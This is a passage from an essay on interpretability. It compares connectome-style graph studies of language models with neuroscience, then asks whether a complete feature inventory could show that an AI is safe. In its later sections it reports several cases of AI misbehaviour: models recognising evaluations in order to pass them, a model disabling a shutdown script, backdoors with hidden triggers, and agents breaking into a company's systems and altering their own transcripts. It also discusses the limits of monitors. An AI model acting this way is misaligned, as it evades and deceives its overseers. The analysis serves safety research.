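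Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found structure but revealed far less than an engineering student knows about the chip. The student would explain the chip in terms of parts of intermediate size, such as registers and adders, and what each does with its inputs. A perfect list of transistors doesn't include these parts, and a perfect list of latents might also lack their equivalents.

The study shows that complete data isn't enough when the methods are poor, but it leaves open whether better methods would work. The researchers only started the games and never varied the input, and they say that removing transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. People who study language models can do this. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas latents with the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a much more precise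 test than removing parts and watching for failure. But it only helps explain how the model answers one kind of question, and nobody has combined such explanations into an account of a whole model.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists use "connection" in three senses, and all three apply to language models:

- Structural connectivity is the wiring, which in a model means links computed from the weights, such as virtual weights.
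- Functional connectivity is a statistical relationship between activities, such as the correlation between two latents over many tokens.
- Effective connectivity is the influence of one unit on another, which researchers can measure by changing the first and watching the second.

Suppose a latent for football activates one latent for goals and another for stadiums, and those two have no link to each other. They have a strong functional connection because they fire together, but they have no structural connection. They also have no effective connection, because changing one does not affect the other. Conversely, two latents can have a large virtual weight between them and never fire together.

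Measuring every effective connection by experiment would take too long, so researchers sometimes estimate it from derivatives. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 position paper on borrowing methods from neuroscience, works this out for gated neurons such as SwiGLU neurons, whose activation is φ(g)u, with gate g, up value u and a function φ such as SiLU. If an earlier unit writes the direction v, the estimated strength of its connection to the neuron on one token is

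(φ′(g) u (w_gate · v) + φ(g) (w_up · v))²

Here φ′ is the slope of φ, and w_gate and w_up are the directions the neuron reads. Averaging over many tokens gives one strength for the link.

However, the estimate applies only to very small changes. Suppose u is 3, w_gate · v is 0.5 and w_up · v is 0. The estimated strength is about 2.5 with the gate open at 4, and 0.006 with the gate closed at −4. But if the earlier unit writes 16 units of v, it raises the gate from −4 to 4 and the neuron's activation from −0.2 to 11.8. An experiment would show this large effect, but the derivative at −4 barely reflects it. Because the estimate is squared, it is also the same whether the earlier unit raises or lowers the activation.

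### Latents that fire together

Once researchers have defined the connections, they can treat a whole model as a graph and describe it with the statistics that neuroscientists use for brains. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin, ICML workshop, 2026) does this for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. The nodes are the latents of transcoders from *Gemma Scope 2*, with 16,384 latents in each layer. Each layer has its own graph, based on which latents fired together on a million tokens of educational web text.

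They looked for four properties that neuroscientists have found in the cortex:

- small-world structure, in which nodes form tight clusters but any two are only a few steps apart
- communities with more edges inside them than between them
- a few hubs with very many edges
- a difference between the pattern of wiring and the pattern of activity

Both models had all four, with values that Deng and Jin describe as similar to the cortex's. The hubs and communities were also interpretable. Deng and Jin suggest that learning to predict text pushes a model towards a brain-like organization.

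The text alone might produce much of this pattern. Words about cooking occur together, so latents for them would fire together in almost any model that detected the words. Heap and colleagues found that even networks with random weights give latents with accurate descriptions, so it would be important to compare this graph with the same graph for an untrained Gemma.

Latents that fire rarely also make it hard to decide when to draw an edge. A layer with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. If every latent fired independently on one token in 10,000, roughly 1.3 million pairs would still fire together at least once in a million tokens. The graph would therefore depend heavily on whether one coincidence was enough to draw an edge.

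### Grouping latents into parcels

Maps of the human brain often divide the cortex into regions called parcels, because researchers can't follow billions of separate cells. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, similarly divide SAE latents into parcels, grouping those that respond alike to a large set of tasks. They chose 270 parcels after comparing groupings of 10 to 300 with a score that rewards clear clusters, good descriptions and little duplication. They did most of this work on Gemma 2 2B and repeated some of it on Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

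The parcels have names such as "Contradiction Analysis" and "Geographic Retrieval". Texts that activate the same parcel had an average similarity of 0.638, compared with 0.433 for texts from different parcels. Almost any reasonable clustering would give a difference in this direction. Stronger evidence comes from a test on new examples, in which the parcels' descriptions predicted activation more accurately than descriptions of random clusters did.

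The links in this map combine two kinds of connectivity. Sun and colleagues first estimate directed structural links between parcels in different layers. They then measure functional coupling, which is how closely the activities of two parcels vary together across the tokens of an answer. They interpret this coupling within the structural map and recognize that coupling alone doesn't show that one parcel influences another.

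The researchers compared the coupling between parcels when the model gave true and false answers. On a test of common misconceptions, a parcel for checking truth and one for detecting affirmation were more strongly coupled when the model answered truthfully, with a P value of 0.0087. But 270 parcels form 36,315 pairs, and if the researchers tested them all without a correction, about 316 would reach that level by chance. On a different test, the coupling between two fact-retrieval parcels differed between true and false answers with a P value of 0.000002. With so many pairs, a value that low would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this link is better supported but not certain.

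The experiments on whole parcels are more convincing than the evidence for individual links. Sun and colleagues strengthened parcels that were more active in truthful answers and suppressed those that were more active in false ones, and the model's accuracy improved on three sets of questions. This shows that the parcels affect the answers, but not that 270 is the right number, since a different grouping of the same latents might work equally well.

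Parcel activity was also used to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.407 with the scans, compared with 0.367 for the best alternative based on language-model activity. Parcels may therefore summarize a story's meaning well, but a model and a brain can respond to the same meanings without having similar wiring.

### Attention heads as brain regions

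*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses attention heads as nodes. Heads are part of the model's design, so this avoids the dispute over units, but the graph omits the MLP blocks. The researchers state that they are borrowing methods from neuroscience, not claiming that transformers work like brains.

They calculate structural connectivity from the weights. One part of it measures how much of the information that head A writes could pass on through a later head B:

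SC_V(A→B) = ‖W_OV^A W_OV^B‖

The matrix W_OV describes how a head transforms the information it moves. The vertical bars stand for the overall size of the product, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two similar terms measure how A could affect where B attends, and the total is the sum of all three terms.

For functional connectivity, the researchers measure the length of the vector that each head writes at every token and correlate these lengths between heads. Heads in one layer all read the same residual stream, which can make them seem related when they aren't. They therefore subtract the part of each head's activity that is predictable from the length of the stream.

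Before collecting data from Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers wrote down what they expected to find. The model's 1,024 attention heads come in groups of four that share some of their weights. Correlations were about twice as strong between heads in the same group (0.360) as between heads from different groups in the same layer (0.176). A standard community-finding algorithm that had no information about the groups placed an average of 79.5% of each group in one community, compared with 68.5% after the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer. This shows that the method can find a known part of the model's design, although the shuffled result was already quite high.

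They also tested it on a circuit in GPT-2 Small that other researchers had found by experiment. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It contains 26 heads in seven roles. The agreement between the communities and these roles, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 or 0.41, depending on the measure of functional connectivity. A copy of the model with random weights scored 0.05, and shuffling the roles among the 26 heads gave an average of about 0.17.

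These controls are good, but they don't rule out one simpler explanation. Heads with the same role in this circuit tend to be in nearby layers, and heads in the same layer have strongly correlated activity. Communities that mostly followed the layers would therefore partly match the roles. Shuffling the roles only among heads at similar depths would test for this.

Structure was a poor guide to function in all three models the researchers studied, so a chart of the weights would look very different from a chart of joint activity. The correlation between the structural and functional strengths of the links was only 0.075 overall in Llama-3.1-8B, though it reached 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160M and 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 Small. Even at 0.40, the wiring accounts for only 16% of the variation in how strongly heads' activities are related.

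### How the method can create the result

Each of these graphs depends on many choices. *A Path Already Walked* argues that a claim about a model's graph means little unless the researchers state:

- what the nodes are
- how they turn effects, including negative ones, into edges
- which prompts they used
- what null model they compared the graph with
- what behaviour the graph is supposed to predict

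A null model is a randomized version of the graph that keeps some of its properties. According to the paper, a statistic given without these details may mainly reflect how the researchers prepared the data.

The small-world ratio is a good example:

σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

C is the chance that two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other, and L is the average number of steps between two nodes. C_rand and L_rand are the average values of C and L in the null model. A ratio well above 1 means the graph is much more clustered than the null model without having much longer paths.

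Consider an invented graph with 1,000 nodes and an average of ten edges per node. Suppose C is 0.3 and L is 3.6. In a completely random graph of this size, C is about 0.01 and L about 3, which gives

σ = (0.3 / 0.01) / (3.6 / 3) = 25

If the researchers used a null model that keeps the graph's communities and shuffles only the edges within and between them, the shuffled graph might have a C of 0.25 and an L of 3.6, and σ would fall to 1.2. If they instead lowered the cut-off for drawing an edge until each node had 100 edges, C might rise to 0.4 and L fall to 1.9. A random graph with that many edges has a C of 0.1 and an L of about 1.9, so σ would be 4. The same data can therefore give a σ of 25, 4 or 1.2, depending on the null model and the cut-off.

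Correlations make this problem worse because they produce clusters automatically. If latents A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. With a cut-off of 0.6, the three will always form a triangle. Nothing forces these triangles to form in a random graph with the same number of edges, so almost any graph of strong correlations will look small-world in comparison.

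Even in a real connectome, applying a threshold can greatly change the number of edges. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* describes the female fly's brain as a graph with about 15.1 million edges. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives 2.7 million for the same 139,255 neurons after applying a threshold. The average neuron sends about 108 connections in the first graph and 19 in the second.

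Signals may also not spread widely in a small-world graph, even though its paths are short. The fly's brain has short paths between almost any two neurons, but *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds that a model of the brain's activity is best described by small, independent groups of neurons, and that stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. According to the paper, experiments still have to settle how far signals travel in a real fly.

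### Which studies meet the standard

Li and colleagues come closest on the statistics. They define their nodes and edges, fix the text, use four kinds of randomization and compare a trained model with a random one. However, one of their choices has an effect that the statistics hide. They run the community algorithm with 16 settings of a parameter γ, from 0.5 to 2, and keep the result with the highest modularity, a score that has the form

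share of connection strength inside communities − γ × share expected by chance

For any given set of communities, this score falls as γ rises, so the highest score almost always comes from the lowest setting, 0.5, which favours a few large communities. Heads that belong together are more likely to end up in the same community when communities are large, which helps explain why the shuffled data also scored well. The comparison with shuffled data is still fair, but trying 16 settings instead of only the lowest makes almost no difference.

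Li and colleagues also don't test whether their graph predicts behaviour. They present it as a source of ideas for experiments and acknowledge that they haven't yet used it to find an unknown circuit.

Sun and colleagues do better on behaviour, because they changed the parcels and measured the effect on the model's answers. Their comparisons with random clusters support the parcels, but not the pattern of links between them. To test that pattern, they could compare the real graph with one that has the same number of links between each pair of layers but shuffles which parcels the links join.

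Deng and Jin's abstract specifies the nodes and the text, but it gives neither a null model nor the values behind the comparison with the cortex. Of the studies' findings, their finding of small-world structure is the most vulnerable to the problem of automatic triangles. Their claim that language models and brains share an organization needs these missing details more than the other studies' claims do, because many unrelated kinds of network are also small-world.

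*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) treats such statistics more cautiously. It reports that graphs of attention heads were more integrated when a model combined pieces of information than when it preserved them. The paper doesn't use this result as its main evidence, because it depends on how the graphs were built and displayed.

Graphs of joint activity can be useful when researchers follow them with experiments. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues used a handful of prompts to find groups of SAE latents that fire together for a country or for a relation such as "capital city". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways. Amplifying a country group and a relation group together produced the answer that fits the new combination. This result is much narrower than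 a connectome of the whole model, but it doesn't depend on a choice of null model, because the researchers tested the groups by their effect on the model's answers.

*A Path Already Walked* proposes an equally narrow test of the statistics. Researchers would take two or three families of models, one kind of node and a fixed set of prompts, and build one graph from interventions and another from correlations. They would check whether the shape of either graph predicts behaviour better than a count of the important components does.

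## Whether a complete inventory could show that an AI is safe

Developers judge a model's safety mostly by testing its behaviour. But they can't test every input, and some models recognize when they are being tested. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing the tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers then took the direction in the model's activations that represents being in an evaluation and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8% (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The correction was only partial, so the true rate may have been higher.

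With a complete inventory, researchers might be able to check whether a model is safe by searching a list of what it represents, instead of waiting for it to misbehave. They call this idea enumerative safety.

### The argument and its premises

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed using a complete inventory of a network's features to show that an AI is safe. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes this idea as a "north star" for Olah's team's research. The goal is to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Results in machine learning usually concern average performance on inputs like those in a test set, but "never" also covers strange inputs and inputs designed by an attacker. There are far too many possible inputs to check, but a list of features is finite.

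The argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous behaviour depends on identifiable features.
2. The inventory contains all of them.
3. The descriptions hold on inputs that nobody has tried.
4. Harmless features cannot combine into a harmful plan.

If all four are true, a model with no dangerous features in its inventory will not behave dangerously. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative and thinks there is a significant chance it won't work.

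Elhage and colleagues also note that it would be too simple to check only that the inventory has no feature for deception. A model that can summarize a crime novel has to represent deception, whether or not it ever deceives anyone. They suggest trying to show instead that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. Proving this would require a complete map of the links as well as a complete list of features.

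### Whether dangerous behaviour has its own features

Some unwanted behaviour depends on a feature that researchers can find. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature, which kept the relevant attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

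However, someone reading through an inventory would probably have approved of an entry for refusal. The researchers connected refusal to wrong answers because they had started from those answers.

Other behaviour may have no dangerous feature behind it. Nanda and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, although the behaviour looks like self-preservation. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. An auditor could have searched the inventory for a self-preservation feature and found none, even though the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script.

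The best reply is that the argument only needs to cover deliberate harm, and developers can catch confusion in other ways. Olah suggests this limit but says it is very unclear how to define "deliberate" precisely.

### Entries that the list lacks

Today's dictionaries are far from complete, and even the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked many London boroughs.

An auditor doesn't need the inventory to include the boroughs, and the features behind a serious plan may be common enough to be on it. But the inventory would miss a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Whoever plants the backdoor will choose a trigger that ordinary text doesn't contain, so an SAE trained on ordinary text would have no entry for it.

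A list of neurons has an advantage here because it includes every neuron, even if the trigger never occurs. But the backdoor might involve many neurons, each with an accurate description that sounds harmless.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

The latent for tokens that start with S shows how a description can seem right and still fail, because it doesn't fire on "short". More testing makes such surprises rarer but can't rule them out. Suppose a description makes no mistakes on n independent passages. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate p that fits this result is given by

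(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which makes p about 3/n. After a million passages without a mistake, the description could still fail 3 times in a million, or 3,000 times in a billion requests. Even this assumes that the new inputs resemble the old ones, and attackers would deliberately look for inputs that don't.

Researchers could avoid sampling by working from the weights, which are the same for every input. Olah points out that for small enough circuits, claims about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's researchers similarly studied a small circuit and predicted that long lists would make the model close too few brackets. For a large model, a proof would have to cover a huge number of interacting parts. A proof that used latents instead of neurons would also have to bound the reconstruction error on every input.

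### Harmless parts in a harmful plan

Suppose a model has features for customer records, for writing emails and for the name of a rival company. None of these is dangerous by itself, but a plan that uses all three could leak the records.

Something similar seems to happen when people train a model to misbehave. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had acquired backdoors and other hidden behaviours through finetuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had. An inventory of the neurons could therefore look much the same before and after a model becomes dangerous.

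There are too many combinations of features to check one at a time. The 12 million working latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary form about 72 trillion pairs, and the plan to leak customer records involves three features, so finding it would mean checking triples, which are far more numerous. Attribution graphs show which features work together on one prompt, but they become less reliable over long chains of links.

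Olah answers that features may be organized, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 are. He compares a model to a large database, which people can understand despite its many entries because it has a structure. If features are organized this way, auditors might check families of features instead of individual ones. This is a reasonable hope, but most of his examples come from image models, and he says superposition has made such structure much harder to find in language models.

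### Auditing with a partial list

The strong claim, that an inventory could prove that an AI is not dangerous, fails if any of the four premises is false. A weaker claim is that even a partial list helps auditors find problems. For this, only some of the entries have to be useful, but auditors who found no problems using a partial list would have little reason to feel reassured.

Auditing games test the weaker claim. In one that Nanda and colleagues describe, researchers finetuned a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. SAEs helped them find the goal. But searching by meaning, a much simpler method, also worked well, so the game is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed.

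A list can also be used to check later versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of their methods need only the weights. If finetuning mostly reuses old functions, descriptions written for the original should still be useful for many models derived from it.

One study tested methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through something like a backdoor. Someone who only asked the model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Examining a model's parts can therefore add to ordinary testing, even without a complete inventory.

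Auditors can also work without an inventory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that describes whole activation vectors in ordinary text, and gave it to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

### SAE probes for harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical safety task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation vector by a weight learned from examples labelled harmful or harmless, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total passes a threshold. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of one or a few latents.

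The researchers expected the SAE probes to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

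| Probe | Training prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit them | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE latents | Fitted them | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, and these probes also did significantly worse on the new prompts. So the SAE was losing information about harmful intent as well as dividing it among many latents.

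This doesn't show that the model has a harmful-intent feature that the SAE missed. The researchers point out that the probe may have combined many other concepts. Olah gives a similar example from image models, where a probe can find a "dog head" direction in a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes, even though the network has no dog-head detector until a later layer. A probe can therefore be very good at detecting harmful intent without corresponding to an entry in the inventory.

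Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes in several difficult settings. The SAE probes sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues did find SAEs useful for noticing flaws in their data. Their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in how often they ended with brackets, and a probe could have relied on this difference instead of on harmfulness. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws about as well with simpler methods.

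These results count against SAEs when someone already knows what to look for and has examples of it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes how probes also worked on reward hacking, a known problem in which a model cheats to get a high score. Probes help much less with dangers nobody has thought of, which is where an inventory was supposed to have the advantage.

### The Jacobian lens

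Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It converts an activation vector into a ranked list of the words that the vector tends to make the model output, immediately or later in the text. It doesn't need a dictionary or labelled examples.

For each layer l, the researchers compute a matrix

J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

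Here h_l is the residual stream at layer l and h_final is the stream after the last layer. The derivative, called a Jacobian, gives the change in each coordinate of h_final for a small change in each coordinate of h_l. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts, counting effects on the same token and on later ones. The average captures what a vector generally leads the model to say, not how the model uses it in one particular text. To read a vector, they compute

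scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

where W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to score possible next tokens. The norm function puts the vector on a standard scale, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and later layers on average swap the two coordinates. The vector (3, 1) then becomes (1, 3). If "boat" gets its score from the first coordinate and "fake" from the second, the top word is "fake". Reading the original vector directly would have given "boat". The logit lens, an older method, can make this mistake in early layers.

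In safety tests of Claude models, the researchers found words such as "leverage" and "panic" in the readouts even when the models' answers didn't express these ideas. Sometimes "fake" or "fictional" appeared because a model recognized that it was being evaluated, and removing these representations could lead to malicious behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the readouts included "secretly" and "trick".

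The J-lens captures only a small part of an activation vector, but that part has a large influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the representation of each concept into a part made of J-lens directions, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-lens part put a different item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

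When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-lens directions across many layers, the model could still classify text and recall simple facts, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. This suggests a more modest version of enumerative safety. If deliberate deception requires the same kind of reasoning, auditors might need to watch only the 25 or so J-lens directions typically active at once, rather than millions of features.

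The basic J-lens has directions only for concepts that fit in one token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It might not show a harmful habit that takes no reasoning. A comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that the lens finds a model's variables but not how the model computes them. The lens also reads one input at a time, so it can reveal a problem on the current input but can't prove what the model will do on others.

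Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the method after finding that some token positions gave very noisy derivatives. They grouped similar activations, computed a separate matrix for each group, and combined these into one matrix that mostly ignores the noisy groups. The new version finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

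In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that seem important for ensuring good outcomes from advanced AI, measures progress on concrete tasks, and tries simple methods first.

One reason was their experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress largely by how accurately sparse latents reconstructed activations. In hindsight, they didn't know what an improvement in reconstruction meant for their goals, and they learned far more from practical tests. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things in a model. They also noticed that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding, while nearly complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach.

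Another reason was that AI models had changed. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) quotes the team's view that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long chains of reasoning by agents in complex environments.

Nanda and colleagues disagree about how much ambitious work there should be, but they don't say it should stop. One reader objected that demanding a clear path to impact discourages important discoveries, since nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but suspects that too many already do. Nanda has become more pessimistic. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

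Anthropic's team explained its own shift in December 2026, and the reasons Lindsey gives have more to do with urgency than with failed methods. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

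Henry describes an investigation that lacked this information. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and the investigators found small, successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

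DeepMind changed its priorities partly because of disappointing results, which are a reason to doubt that SAEs will lead to a useful complete inventory. Anthropic's change would make sense even if a complete inventory were possible in ten years, because the company needs to monitor its models now.

### The case for full description by AI agents

Cammarata disagrees with the pessimists. If most neurons are understandable, as he argues, researchers don't need to train a second model to extract a list of features. They can study the network itself and have many AI agents run the experiments.

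Describing and testing every neuron looks manageable. If an agent needs ten minutes per neuron, 1,000 agents would finish the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B in about three days. Tigges and colleagues have already used agents to describe the neurons of a larger model. But there are about 98 billion pairs of neurons, and at ten minutes per pair, the same agents would need nearly 1,900 years to test them all. They would have to choose which combinations to test, and they could skip a dangerous one.

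Olah raised a different worry in 2023, that people who use AI to check whether AI is safe have to trust the AI that does the checking. He thinks there are probably ways around this, but that many would make interpretability likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He also suggests a compromise in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts. Descriptions of neurons suit this fairly well, because an independent program can test whether a description predicts a neuron's activity.

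An auditing game could test Cammarata's expectation. One group would plant hidden behaviours in some models and leave others alone. Agents would describe every neuron without knowing which models had been altered, and a separate group would try to identify the altered models using only the descriptions and links. If this worked better than probes, ordinary prompting and simple searches, it would support the weak claim. It still wouldn't be proof, because by the same calculation as before, catching 300 out of 300 altered models would leave a miss rate of up to 1%, and real dangers may not resemble planted ones.

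Failures would also be informative. If the auditors missed a behaviour because some descriptions were wrong, more experiments might fix the problem. Missing it even though every neuron involved was accurately described would be much stronger evidence against the whole approach, because the danger would have come from how the neurons combined.
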